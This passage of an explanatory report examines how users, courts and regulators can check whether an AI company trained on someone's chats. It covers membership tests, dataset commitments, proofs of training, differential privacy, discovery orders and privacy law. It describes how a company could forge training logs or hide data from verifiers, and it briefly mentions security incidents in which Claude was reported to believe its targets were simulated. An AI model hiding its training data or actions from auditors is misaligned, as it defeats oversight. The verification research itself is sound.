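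The company can test whether the program worked by searching the training files for the text of, say, 10,000 stored chats from users who had opted out. If a reliable search found none, the program probably let through fewer than 3 in 10,000 such chats. This would support the answer much better than a copy of the privacy policy, although an unusual account could still be an exception.

How much a company's failure to find a claimant's chats proves depends on where it looked, how much of the original data it still had, and how often its search misses chats that are present. Suppose there was a 50% chance that the company had trained on the claimant's chats, and that its search would miss them 20% of the time. Finding nothing would lower the chance to about 17%. If the company had already deleted a third of the training files, finding nothing would lower the chance only to about 32%. A claimant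 should therefore ask for the list of files searched, the dates they cover, and the results of a test in which the company planted chats in the files and checked whether its search found them.

A company can answer "We cannot tell" when there is a gap in the records linking a user's conversations to the model. This can be the most honest of the three answers, and it is close to what OpenAI said on 8 September about de-identified data from Buckmaster and Alpöge. A company that gives this answer should still explain where the gap is, because it may be able to rule out part of the claim, for example from the date when it stopped collecting data.

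A company that keeps poor records can give everyone this answer and avoid both the cost of a search and the risk of finding something. Regulators or courts would have to remove that advantage, for instance by requiring companies to keep logs for as long as a model is in use.

### Keeping the link or cutting it

To trace one user's chats reliably, a company has to keep the link between users and chats that de-identification removes, but privacy law gives it reasons not to. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, data that a company can still connect to a person through a separate key is personal data, while truly anonymous data falls outside the law. Article 11 does not require a company to keep identifying information just to answer people's requests, though a person can provide extra information that identifies their data.

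The most useful extra information a claimant can provide is usually a distinctive passage from the chat. OpenAI suggests that people who make requests about training data provide their name, relevant web addresses or examples of the model's answers. These work for someone whose details appear on public websites, but a private chat usually has no web address, the filter may have masked the name, and the model may never repeat the text.

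Most users are probably better off if the company removes the link between accounts and training records. People use ChatGPT as a therapist or a friend, as Cox notes, and a stolen list of those links could expose what millions of them had said. Keeping the list would put all users at risk for the benefit of the few who will ever need to prove that a company trained on their ideas.

A company could encrypt the list and give the key to an outside body. That body would use the key only for a dispute and destroy it when the company retired the model. This would work for people who had not expected a dispute, but the list would still exist, and a court could order its release for other purposes.

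Alternatively, the company could give the user a receipt. When it de-identified a chat, it would send the new random number to the user's device and keep no list of its own. A claimant could later present the number, and the company could look up every file and training run that used the chat. The main disadvantages are that users would lose receipts and that someone who stole one could learn what had happened to the chat. Receipts also could not help with chats from before the system began. They would probably still be the better choice for researchers who want protection in future, because only people who kept their receipts would remain traceable.

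### Trusting the record keeper

All of this evidence comes from the company under suspicion, which writes the log, chooses which files to search and decides how to describe the results. Even a company that is trying to be open can misinterpret its own records. In July, Anthropic attributed its security incidents mainly to operational failures and said Claude had believed its targets were simulated. In September, after studying the transcripts more closely, it wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims about what Claude believed.

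Anthropic published that correction itself, which is a reason to trust it more. But it found the fourth incident only because it was preparing records for an outside organisation, and a single claimant can't normally make a company do that. Outsiders can also compare a log with other evidence, such as the claimant's exported chats, contractors' files and the dates of training runs. To hide something, a company would have to make all of these agree with the log.

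A digital signature or a cryptographic commitment can show that nobody has changed the log since a certain date, but not that the log was complete on that date. If an employee had added the mathematician's chat to a training file without logging it, the log would still pass the check, and an expert who relied on the log would wrongly conclude that the company had never used the chat.

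## Proving that conversations were not used

A company that wants to prove it did not use a claimant's chat has to account for everything it trained the model on, at every stage, and show that nothing is missing. This is much harder than proving that the chat was used, which only requires finding it in one training file, because an outsider can't tell a complete record from one that omits a single file.

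### When the dates are enough

If a company finished a model before a conversation took place, it only has to show when it finalized the weights and that those weights produced the disputed output. It does not have to reveal any training data. To prove the date, it can hash the weights file when training ends and publish the hash or submit it to an independent timestamping service.

It is harder to show that the dated model wrote the disputed output. *Proof of Unlearning* (2022) describes a dishonest company that claims to have deleted data, points to a clean model as evidence, and keeps serving customers from the old one. An auditor with the dated weights and the saved session could rerun parts of the session and compare the results. A company could also attach a cryptographic proof to each answer, showing which model produced it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026)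 lists one system that took about 13 minutes to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens, and a vendor's report of 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-weight model.

To settle the Navier–Stokes dispute with dates, OpenAI would have had to show that it froze every training file before Buckmaster and Alpöge wrote the relevant drafts. The date of the weights would not have been enough, because the company began training the model after the pair's breakthrough.

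### Committing to a dataset

A company can commit to the contents of a dataset at a given date, without publishing them, by building a hash tree. It hashes every item, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until one hash remains. This last hash, the root, is the commitment. The root is 32 bytes long with a common hash function, but changing any item would change it. A billion items need 30 rounds of pairing, because 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion.

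To prove that an item is in the tree, the company reveals the 30 sibling hashes along the item's path to the root. The claimant combines them with the item's own hash, one at a time, and checks that the result matches the published root.

To prove that an item is absent, the company must first have sorted the items by their hashes. Suppose the hash of the mathematician's chat would fall between the items in places 412 and 413. The company reveals the hashes of those two items and their paths, which shows that nothing lies between them. The proof takes about 60 hashes, or less than two kilobytes. The claimant needs to send only the hash of the chat, so they do not have to show anyone the unpublished lemma again.

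A dishonest company could hide the chat by putting it out of order, so an auditor would have to check the sorting. Alternatively, the company could use a tree that has a place for every possible hash, with nearly all places empty. It would then prove that the chat is absent by showing that its place is empty. The proof would still need only about 30 hashes per path, since the hashes of empty branches are known in advance.

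These proofs work only for exact text. If a filter had masked one name in the chat, the company could truthfully prove that the original was absent. It could reduce this problem by committing to short overlapping passages instead of whole chats, so that masking a name would alter only the passages containing it. With a passage starting at each of 15 trillion tokens, a path would need 44 hashes, and storing the hashes of all the passages would take about 480 terabytes. A large company could afford this, but the method would not reveal a summary or a synthetic exercise that used the lemma in different words.

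*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) calls membership in a training set "an inherently fuzzy concept" and recommends that definitions also cover where data came from and how the company processed it. A company that commits to a dataset should therefore commit to the raw chats it selected, the files it made from them, and the provenance log that connects the chats to the files.

A root published after a complaint shows only what the company had in its files by then. Even a root published before training doesn't prove which data the model was trained on, because the company could commit to one dataset and train on another.

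### Replaying parts of the training run

To close that gap, a verifier needs evidence that the committed data produced the released weights. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed a log for the related purpose of showing that someone had done the work of training a model. The log contains intermediate checkpoints, the data used between them, signatures of that data, and the training settings. A verifier retrains the model from one checkpoint on the listed data and measures how far the result is from the next checkpoint. Different hardware gives slightly different results, so the verifier must accept small distances.

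Researchers soon found ways to cheat. A trainer could start a fake run from supposedly random weights that were already close to the finished model, or construct training examples that pushed the weights in a chosen direction. According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), such false proofs can take few resources to produce. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) concluded that nobody could yet formally prove that this kind of check resists cheating, and suggested wider use of commitments to the data.

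Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, made the dataset itself determine the random choices in training. The trainer hashes every item d₁ to dₙ, adds a number r of their own choosing, and calculates

seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r)

where H is the hash function. The seed fixes the model's starting weights and the order of the data. If the trainer later changed one character of one item, the seed would change, and the new order would not match the checkpoints.

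The verifier also tests whether the model trained on each stretch of data at the time recorded in the log. The test looks for the short-lived rise, found by Speck and Shepard, in the probability a model assigns to a text just after training on it. Choi and colleagues observed this rise in GPT-2 with 124 million weights and in other models with up to a billion. Testing 1% of the data would take about 1.3% as much computing as the original training.

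This test can expose a trainer who claims to have used data they left out. It cannot find a text that the trainer used but did not declare, because the verifier doesn't know which text to test. Retraining a stretch can reveal the extra data, and in one experiment it worked when undeclared text made up 5% of the stretch. But Choi and colleagues say their method does not catch small additions and so cannot yet detect copyright violations. A claimant's chats would be a very small addition. The mathematician's 400,000 tokens would fit into one of the 18,000 updates in the GPT-2 run.

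The method might still help a regulator, because an archive of millions of users' chats would be much harder to hide. However, it doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because the training data does not exist in advance. The verifier must also see the company's data, weights and code.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that records every training update as it happens. Each entry depends on the previous one and contains a hash of the data and fingerprints of the weights before and after the update. The system also replays a random sample of updates during training. If the company secretly trained the model between two recorded updates, the fingerprints would almost certainly stop matching. To avoid detection, it would have to hide the user's chat in a recorded update that the system did not replay.

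If the system replayed 1% of updates, it would miss a chat hidden in one update 99% of the time. If the company spread undeclared data over 300 updates, the system would detect it about 95% of the time. Liu and Sharma built the system mainly to detect enough added text to sabotage a model, and it almost always detected that much. To catch a single chat reliably, it would have to replay nearly every update, which would roughly double the computing needed for training.

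In tests on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, the system added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use. The verifier needs access to the training data as well as the model to catch a trainer who falsely claims to have left a text out. The practical version also relies on a disguised program that runs on the trainer's own computers, and it assumes the trainer cannot tamper with that program.

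### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof can show that someone carried out a calculation correctly without revealing its private inputs. In principle, it could cover every update, so the company could not secretly train on a chat. The company commits to the data, the weights and the intermediate results, and writes the training step as a set of equations. The verifier asks for the answers to randomly chosen checks, which a false calculation would fail with overwhelming probability.

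Much of training consists of adding up long lists of products, and a method called sumcheck makes these sums easy to verify. In each round, the verifier picks a random number and the problem halves in size, so a sum of a billion terms needs only about 30 rounds. Checking the finished proof takes milliseconds to seconds.

Producing the proof is much slower, because the company has to account for every intermediate value using a kind of exact arithmetic that AI chips do not handle well. Xia and colleagues report that proving one fine-tuning step for a 7-billion-weight model used 2.9 terabytes of graphics memory in total. Their system processed one layer at a time so that the work would fit on a single processor.

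Still, proofs of training have improved a lot. *zkDL* (2023) presented what it called the first zero-knowledge proof of deep learning training. Kaizen (2024) took about 15 minutes to prove each training step of an image model, according to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). Xia and colleagues now list a system that proves a fine-tuning step for models with 3 billion to 13 billion weights in two to four minutes.

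Proving a fine-tuning step takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself. A company could prove a run of 1,000 steps in less than three days on one processor, or sooner by proving several steps at once. But these steps adjust only a small add-on to the model. Even at the same ratio, proving all of pre-training would take a thousand times as much computing as the pre-training itself, which no leading company could afford.

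Secrecy is another obstacle. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that such a proof hides the data and weights but not the training procedure, because the verifier has to know which calculation the company is proving. Companies often treat that procedure as a trade secret.

Liang and colleagues prove the finished model's loss on a given text, which avoids the computation needed to prove the training. The company commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses the text, and the company proves the model's loss on it. For a 13-billion-weight model and 512 tokens, proving the main operations took 131 seconds. The proof does not show which data the company trained on, but it could make a membership test or canary test more trustworthy. At that speed, an auditor could get proven losses for a canary and 999 unused strings in about 36 hours without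 seeing the weights.

The same approach could prove facts about a dataset. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which a company commits to its data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can later ask for the result of any calculation on the committed data or weights. For example, a claimant's auditor could ask how many training texts contain a certain phrase, and the company would prove the answer without revealing the texts.

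### Hardware that vouches for the run

Special hardware can provide similar evidence much faster, if the verifier trusts the manufacturer. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that the owner's other software can't read or alter. When a program starts there, the hardware signs a hash of it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer, a process called attestation. An outsider can use the signature to check which program ran, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains. Graphics processors perform most of the computation in training, and newer ones also have this protection.

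*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) used an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 to attest which data went into a model. A training set is often too large for the protected memory, so its program has to read the data from an ordinary disk, where someone could change it. The program therefore hashes each record as it reads it and multiplies the hashes. The product does not depend on the order of the records, but it changes if anyone replaces, adds or removes one.

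The measurements added 5.6% to the time needed to train GPT-2 this way, or 0.014% if the whole dataset fitted into protected memory. They added at most 2.3% to the time needed to fine-tune models with up to 8 billion weights. These figures exclude the slowdown from running the hardware in protected mode.

The company would also have to connect the attested product to a sorted hash tree. Chantasantitam and colleagues describe a similar step, in which the hardware certifies that two different hashes came from the same dataset. Their step took 3.65 milliseconds per record. At that rate, a billion records would keep 1,000 processor cores busy for about an hour. The company could then give a claimant a short proof that their chat was absent from the data the program read.

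Every stage would need such a certificate, including the training of any model that generated synthetic data for the disputed one. If the company started from an older model without a certificate, that model could have learned from the chats. Someone would also have to inspect the training program, because the signature identifies the program but does not show that it does what the company claims.

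The hardware is another weak point. The company owns the machines, and Chantasantitam and colleagues do not try to protect against physical tampering. They also leave attested training across many machines to future work, but leading companies train on thousands of chips at once.

| Method | Largest language model in the tests | Reported cost | Could one hidden chat escape? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 1 billion weights | 1.3% of the training compute, plus any retraining | Almost certainly |
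| Liu and Sharma | 2 billion | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | Usually, with 1% of updates replayed |
| Zero-knowledge fine-tuning, listed by Xia and colleagues | 13 billion, training a small add-on | About 1,000 times the original step | No, if the proof covers every step |
| Chantasantitam and colleagues | 8 billion for fine-tuning, 124 million for training from scratch | Up to 2.3% and 5.6% more time | No, if the hardware and program are sound |

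### Different data, same weights

A company might also try to refute a claim by showing that it could have obtained the same weights without the disputed data. Each training update changes the model's weights according to the average gradient of a batch of examples. Suppose a model has a single weight, and a batch contains the disputed text, with a gradient of 3, and another text with a gradient of 1. The average is 2. Two other texts with gradients of 2.5 and 1.5 have the same average, so training on them would change the weight by the same amount. If the company trained on the first batch but logged the second, the log would still pass a replay check.

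In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi and colleagues (2021) proved that two different datasets can sometimes account for the same weights, which they called forging. They were studying machine unlearning, which tries to remove the effect of certain data from a trained model. They argued that auditors must check the process, not just the model, because a company could claim to have unlearned a record without changing the weights.

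In *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023) used forging as a defence against membership claims. For every update that used a disputed image, they drew 200 random batches without it and picked the one whose gradient was closest to the original. This produced a new log without the disputed image and a model very close to the original. The defence worked for at least 98.8% of a set of handwritten digits and 87.8% of a set of small photographs, even against strong tests such as LiRA.

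These were image models with fewer than 6 million weights, so the percentages may not apply to chatbots. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) argues that suitable substitute batches are extremely rare in realistic data. The two papers probably differ mainly in how closely a substitute must match, since Kong and colleagues accepted small errors at each step. A verifier who has to allow for differences between computers must also accept some error.

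Forging also fails for unusual data. Kong and colleagues proved for a simple model that if the disputed example differs from all the others in a certain direction, no combination of the others can reproduce its effect. An unpublished lemma might be unusual in this sense, and a random canary almost certainly would be. In a very large batch, however, a single chat contributes so little to the average that a log without it might still pass verification.

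A better defence is for the company to publish a commitment to its data and their order before training. Kong and colleagues produce the substitute log after someone makes a claim, by which time the company could not change the log without detection. Choi and colleagues' method rules out this kind of forging because replacing one item would change the seed and therefore the order of all the data.

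Whether a company used a conversation depends on what the company did, and forging shows that the model's weights alone can't always reveal this. Kong and colleagues define a refutation as evidence that the company could feasibly have obtained the model without the disputed data. Such evidence might raise doubts about a membership test, but it does not show that the company left the data out. A court should therefore ask when the company made its log, and give little weight to one that appeared only after the claim.

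A forged log doesn't disprove counterfactual influence either. To make up for the missing chat, the company has to choose the other batches carefully. If it had simply removed the chat and trained as usual, it would probably have drawn ordinary batches and ended up with different weights. Counterfactual influence is the difference between the released model and the model that this ordinary training would have produced.

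### Limiting influence whatever the data

Differential privacy lets a company limit the influence of a chat without proving that it left the chat out. It is a way of training that guarantees that the range of likely models would be almost the same with or without one protected unit of data, such as a record or everything from one user. For any outcome,

P(outcome with the unit) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without it) + δ

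where ε and δ are numbers that the company calculates from its training settings. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. The other number, δ, is a small allowance for cases in which the first limit fails.

If the outcome is a positive result from a membership test, the two probabilities are the test's true and false positive rates, so

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

At ε = 1 and a false positive rate of 1%, no test, including any invented later, can detect more than about 2.7% of the data the company used.

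The outcome can also be "the model's answer contains the disputed idea". *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that later calculations cannot weaken the guarantee as long as they do not use the original data again, so the guarantee also covers the model's answers. If a company trained a reward model this way, the guarantee would also cover any chatbot trained on the reward model's scores, provided the chats did not reach the chatbot by another route. Hash trees can't handle this kind of derived data. The table ignores δ, which is normally tiny.

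| ε | Highest true positive rate at 1% false positives | Highest rate of an idea that appears in 1 of 1,000 answers without the data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 1.6 in 1,000 |
| 1 | 2.7% | 2.7 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 7.4% | 7.4 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 55% | 55 in 1,000 |
| 8 | No useful limit | No useful limit |

At ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981, so the formula's upper limit on the true positive rate is above 100%. The guarantee therefore does not rule out a test with a true positive rate of 100%, though a real test may not reach it. The real influence of a chat is usually far below the limit.

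To show that a user's chats probably did not cause a disputed answer, a company relying on the guarantee alone would need an ε of at most 0.69, because the chats could then at most double the rate at which the model expresses the idea. This is the same threshold as for influence scores. The rates are averages over all the models that training might have produced by chance, so the released model could be an exception.

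The company adds this protection during training. It calculates a separate gradient for each protected unit and shortens any that exceed a fixed length, which limits how much any one unit can change the weights. It then adds random noise to the sum of these gradients to hide each unit's remaining contribution. The value of ε depends on the amount of noise, the number of updates and how often the company uses each unit.

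### One record or one user

A differential privacy guarantee that covers each record separately can leave a user with many records almost unprotected. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a model with a billion weights that Google trained entirely with differential privacy, at ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The protected unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. The training text was mainly web pages, code and scientific articles, but if a model were trained on chats with the same guarantee, a user's protection would weaken as their conversations filled more sequences.

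A simple way to extend the guarantee to several records is to multiply ε by their number. A user with four sequences would have an ε of 8, which is too high to give a useful limit. The mathematician's 400,000 tokens would fill about 391 sequences, giving an ε of 782. Each copy also counts as a separate record, and Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times. So a company could truthfully advertise an ε of 2 that gives its heaviest users no meaningful guarantee.

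In *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied two ways to protect users equally. A company can limit how many records it takes from each user and strengthen the protection of each record to match. Or it can combine all of a user's data into a single gradient before capping the gradient's length. A user with 1,000 chats then gets the same guarantee as a user with ten.

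Even this protects accounts rather than ideas. If a mathematician and a colleague both discussed a lemma with the chatbot, as Thom and his colleague did, the lemma would come from two protected units, so the effective ε would double. The guarantee also would not cover a later training stage that reused the chats without protection. VaultGemma's developers similarly point out that applying differential privacy only to fine-tuning does not protect the pre-training data.

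The noise also makes the model worse. VaultGemma scored 52% on a test of easy science questions, compared with 71% for Gemma 3, an ordinary Google model of the same size. On trivia questions, VaultGemma scored 11% and Gemma 3 scored 40%. Google compares VaultGemma's overall performance to that of GPT-2, a slightly larger model from several years earlier. VaultGemma also uses an older design than Gemma 3, so the noise probably doesn't explain the whole difference between them.

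Google found no sign that VaultGemma had memorised its training data. It gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages, and the model never reproduced the next 50, even approximately. Earlier Gemma models trained without differential privacy sometimes did.

Protecting whole users would normally reduce the model's quality more, because the company would have to hide a much larger contribution. It would also remove much of the benefit of training on experts' chats. If only one user has explained a new technique to the chatbot, a strong guarantee for that user means the model can hardly learn it from them. The model could still learn what a thousand specialists have in common.

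The claimant would also need evidence that the company shortened the gradients and added the noise. Xia and colleagues list a zero-knowledge system that proves both, but its largest model had 11.2 million weights and the proof took up to 8.5 seconds per training example. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes a faster method for older equipment. A protected processor generates the noise, updates the model and keeps the evidence, while an ordinary graphics processor calculates the gradients. The protected processor then repeats a random sample of those calculations to catch mistakes or cheating.

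## What courts, regulators and outside auditors can inspect

A claimant has no general right to search a company's records, and an outside auditor usually sees only what the company agrees to show, but judges and regulators can demand more.

### Lawsuits over training data and chats

Before an American civil trial, each side can demand documents and data from the other, a process called discovery. The material must be relevant to a claim or defence, and the effort of producing it must be proportionate to what is at stake. A claimant therefore first needs a claim that the judge does not dismiss early, such as breach of contract or misuse of a trade secret.

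Getting a lawsuit to discovery can be difficult without the evidence that discovery would provide. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, a judge dismissed a related suit by two news sites, Raw Story and AlterNet, in 2024 because they had not shown real, specific harm. A mathematician who lost credit for a famous result could probably show harm more easily, but would still have to give a plausible reason to think the chats had contributed. OpenAI's terms also require private arbitration for most disputes with American users, and discovery there is usually narrower.

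In the copyright cases against OpenAI, the company agreed in 2024 to let authors' lawyers and experts examine training data on a secured computer with no internet connection, after they had signed confidentiality agreements. It also gave *The New York Times* machines for searching the data. The newspaper's lawyers said they had spent more than 150 hours searching when OpenAI engineers erased some of their work. OpenAI replied that a change the *Times* requested had wiped the folder structure of a temporary drive, that no data was lost, and that the *Times* only had to run its searches again. Experts who search on the other side's machines should evidently keep separate copies of their queries and results.

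Those experts were looking for published books and articles. An expert could search for a private chat in the same way, but would need to know which files contained chats and would see other people's conversations while searching.

The publishers also wanted to see ChatGPT's answers to users, because these might reproduce their articles. They asked for 120 million conversation logs, and OpenAI offered 20 million with personal details removed, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). In October 2025 OpenAI proposed to search the 20 million itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' works. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected this in November and ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million. OpenAI (2025) objected, but Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026, and the company says it has complied. In March, Wang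 also ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs of answers from before it installed a filter against copying, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

The sample of 20 million logs would be of almost no use to one claimant. OpenAI keeps tens of billions of logs. If the total were 40 billion, a user with 50 conversations would have about a 2.5% chance of having even one in the sample. The sample covers December 2022 to November 2024 and excludes business, education and API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). It therefore can't include the 2026 chats that Thom and Buckmaster are asking about. The logs also record only what users and ChatGPT wrote, so they don't show whether the company later trained on it.

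Wang's refusal to let OpenAI run the search may help future claimants more than the logs themselves. If one party controls the search tools and decides what counts as a match, the other may be unable to check that the search was complete, as Data Privacy and Security Insider points out. But Stein upheld her rulings because they were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", as quoted in ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. That standard is deferential, so another judge could still accept a search run by the company.

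Privacy concerns did not prevent disclosure in this case. Wang relied on three safeguards: the smaller sample, the removal of personal details, and a court order restricting how the parties could use the logs. Removing personal details would hinder a single claimant, who needs the company to find one person's chats. But the claimant can agree to release their own chats, and an expert would need to see only the passages in the training files that might match them.

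Two proposed class actions filed against OpenAI in 2026 are about users' chats. Plaintiffs in the first allege that OpenAI took sensitive data from millions of young ChatGPT users without valid consent and trained its language models on it, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs*. In the second, two users allege that outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, and that OpenAI therefore misled them about privacy, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. When Law360 reported the filings, no judge had approved a class in either case or ruled on the allegations.

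The children's case is about whether chats were used for training, and the other is about people reading chats. If either goes ahead, the users' lawyers could ask for records that no single user could afford to pursue, such as OpenAI's rules for selecting training chats. A victory in the children's case might establish that OpenAI trained on chats from a whole group of users. Members of that group would then know that their chats were probably eligible, but not whether a particular chat was used to train a particular model.

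### What a European user can request

Thom and Mestre work in the European Union, so under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) they can ask a company whether it processes their personal data, for what purposes, who has received it and how long the company will keep it. They can also ask for a copy of the data. The company normally has one month to reply, or three if the request is complex. Buckmaster, in New York, probably cannot use this right.

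This right is most useful for finding out who has read a chat. In two 2023 rulings, the EU's Court of Justice decided that people can usually learn which specific outside organisations received their data, and when and why a company's staff consulted it. They can't normally learn the employees' names. Thom could therefore ask OpenAI which contractors, if any, had received his conversations, and on what dates its staff had opened them.

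The right is less useful for finding out about training. A chat stored in an account is almost certainly personal data. The Court held in 2017 that a candidate's written exam answers are personal data because they reflect the candidate's knowledge and reasoning, as a mathematician's prompts do. But once the data is de-identified, the company may reply that it can no longer tell which training records are the user's. A synthetic exercise that restates the lemma probably isn't data about the mathematician.

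In practice, a user who files a request can expect account details, stored chats and general information about how the company uses data, but is unlikely to receive a list of the training files that contained their chats. In 2023 the privacy researcher Lukasz Olejnik complained to the Polish regulator that OpenAI had answered parts of his request but had not properly explained how it processed his data for training. In 2024 the campaign group noyb complained in Austria that OpenAI had not adequately answered a request from a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. Both complaints were allegations, but they concern the information a claimant would want.

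Narrow questions are harder to answer with a general statement. A claimant could ask what the training setting was on a certain date, whether the company selected the chat for any training dataset, and when it deleted its copies. If the company refuses on trade secret grounds, a regulator or court can examine the information and decide whether the company must disclose it. The Court of Justice required this in a 2025 case about automated credit decisions, and the same reasoning would probably apply here.

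A user unhappy with the reply can complain to the national data protection authority for free. Thom could complain in Germany, and the German authority would normally pass the case to Ireland, where OpenAI has its main European office. These cases can take years, and by then the company may have retired the model and deleted its training files.

### Data protection authorities and deletion orders

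A European data protection authority can demand any information it needs from a company, enter the company's premises and inspect its equipment. These powers would be enough to investigate one user's claim thoroughly, but authorities have limited staff and tend to investigate practices that affect many people.

In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, said that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two risks are insignificant: that someone could extract information about people in the training set from the model, and that someone could get such information by asking the model questions, even by accident. The Board said authorities should decide case by case, using the company's documentation and its tests for membership inference and extraction. A few months earlier, Hamburg's data protection authority had argued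 that language models store no personal data, so an access request could cover a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not its weights.

A model could pass the Board's test for anonymity even if the company had trained it on the claimant's chats, because text used only once in training can rarely be extracted and a lemma isn't information about a person. The Board also wants authorities to check whether the training was lawful. If it was not, they can order the company to delete some or all of the dataset or, in some cases, the model.

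South Korea's privacy regulator has issued the clearest decision about a chatbot trained on private conversations. Scatter Lab, a start-up, collected KakaoTalk messages through apps that analysed people's relationships, and used them to develop a chatbot called Iruda. In 2021 the regulator found that the company had used about 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 people without removing names, phone numbers and addresses. Users had accepted a policy that mentioned developing new services, but the regulator decided this was not valid consent. It fined the company 103.3 million won, then about $92,000.

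The Korean regulator examined the company's data and determined, for all users at once, whether the company had used their messages to build the chatbot. It did not need to show that any one person's messages had changed the chatbot's behaviour. Italy's regulator also acted for users as a group when it blocked ChatGPT in 2023 until OpenAI gave people a way to object to training. It fined OpenAI €15 million the next year, and OpenAI challenged the decision in court.

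American regulators have made companies destroy models. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled with Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had used its users' pictures to build face-recognition technology. The settlement required Everalbum to delete any models or algorithms it had developed even partly with those pictures. In 2022 the company behind Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children, had to destroy algorithms derived from data it had collected from under-13s without their parents' permission.

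These orders depend on whether data was included in training, not on how much it influenced the model. If the FTC applied the same rule to a leading chatbot, a company could lose a model that cost billions of dollars because of data that barely affected it. A regulator would probably hesitate to order that over one user's chats, but might do so if a company had ignored millions of opt-outs. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Google's parent, to explain, among other things, how they use personal information from chatbot conversations. It issued those orders for a study, so individual users have no right to the answers.

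### Laws that require companies to describe their training data

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. In the European Commission's template, issued in July 2025, developers must state whether they trained the model on data from users' interactions with it, and whether they used data from their other services. It also covers synthetic data and the models that generated it. This requirement applies to models released since 2 August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

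A "no" in the summary would be much more informative to a claimant than a "yes," because "yes" would be equally true of a company that trained on one user chat and a company that trained on a billion. Anthropic has said publicly that Claude was not trained on user transcripts, and a claimant could check whether the summary for the relevant version agrees. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for a false summary.

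Since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to enforce these rules. It can demand documents and, if they are not enough, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access to the model, including its source code. But these evaluations are meant to check compliance with the Act or investigate risks to society as a whole. A business that builds products on a model has a formal right to complain to the Commission about the model's developer, but an ordinary user of a chatbot does not.

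California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a high-level description of the data behind their generative AI systems. The description must state whether the data includes personal information, and when the developer collected it and first used it in development. These dates could settle some claims, but not if the developer reports that collection is continuing. The law itself sets no penalty. xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, sued in December 2025 to block the law, arguing that it would force the company to reveal trade secrets.

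### Shifting the burden of proof

Some legislators want AI developers to bear more of the burden of proof. The TRAIN Act, a bill in the US Congress, would let copyright owners obtain a subpoena from a court clerk without first suing, if they believe in good faith that a developer used their work in training. The developer would have to provide copies of the works it used, or records that identify them with certainty. If it did not comply, a court would presume that it had copied the work unless it proved otherwise.

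Under a bill that French senators introduced in December 2025, a court would presume that an AI system had used a protected work if some indication made this plausible, and the developer would have to disprove it. The indication could come from how the company developed or deployed the system, or from what the system produced, so an output that closely resembled the work might be enough.

The main argument for such rules is that only the developer has the evidence. A presumption would stop companies with poor records from winning by answering "we cannot tell". The TRAIN Act is also fairly mild, because a developer that searches honestly and discloses what it finds never faces the presumption.

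A company may be unable to disprove a false claim that a user's conversations shaped its model, especially if its records are incomplete. Companies might respond by keeping the links between users and training records, which de-identification would otherwise remove.

The accuracy of a presumption depends heavily on the company's records. Suppose 1,000 people make claims, of which 50 are true, and the presumption applies to 40 of the true claims and 95 of the false ones. A company with good logs might disprove 90% of those 95 false claims. About 10 would then succeed alongside the 40 true ones, so 80% of the successful claims would be true. If the company could disprove only 20% of them, 76 false claims would succeed, and only 34% of the successful claims would be true. A presumption is therefore much fairer if the law first requires companies to keep logs and gives them time to do so.

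Neither proposal would help much with an unpublished lemma, because both protect copyright, which covers the mathematician's wording but not the idea. And if the user had agreed to training, proof that the company used the text wouldn't show wrongdoing. A rule for chat users would also have to cover breaches of privacy settings. It would need to apply, for example, when a canary from an opted-out account ranked first among a thousand strings.

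### Evaluators inside the companies

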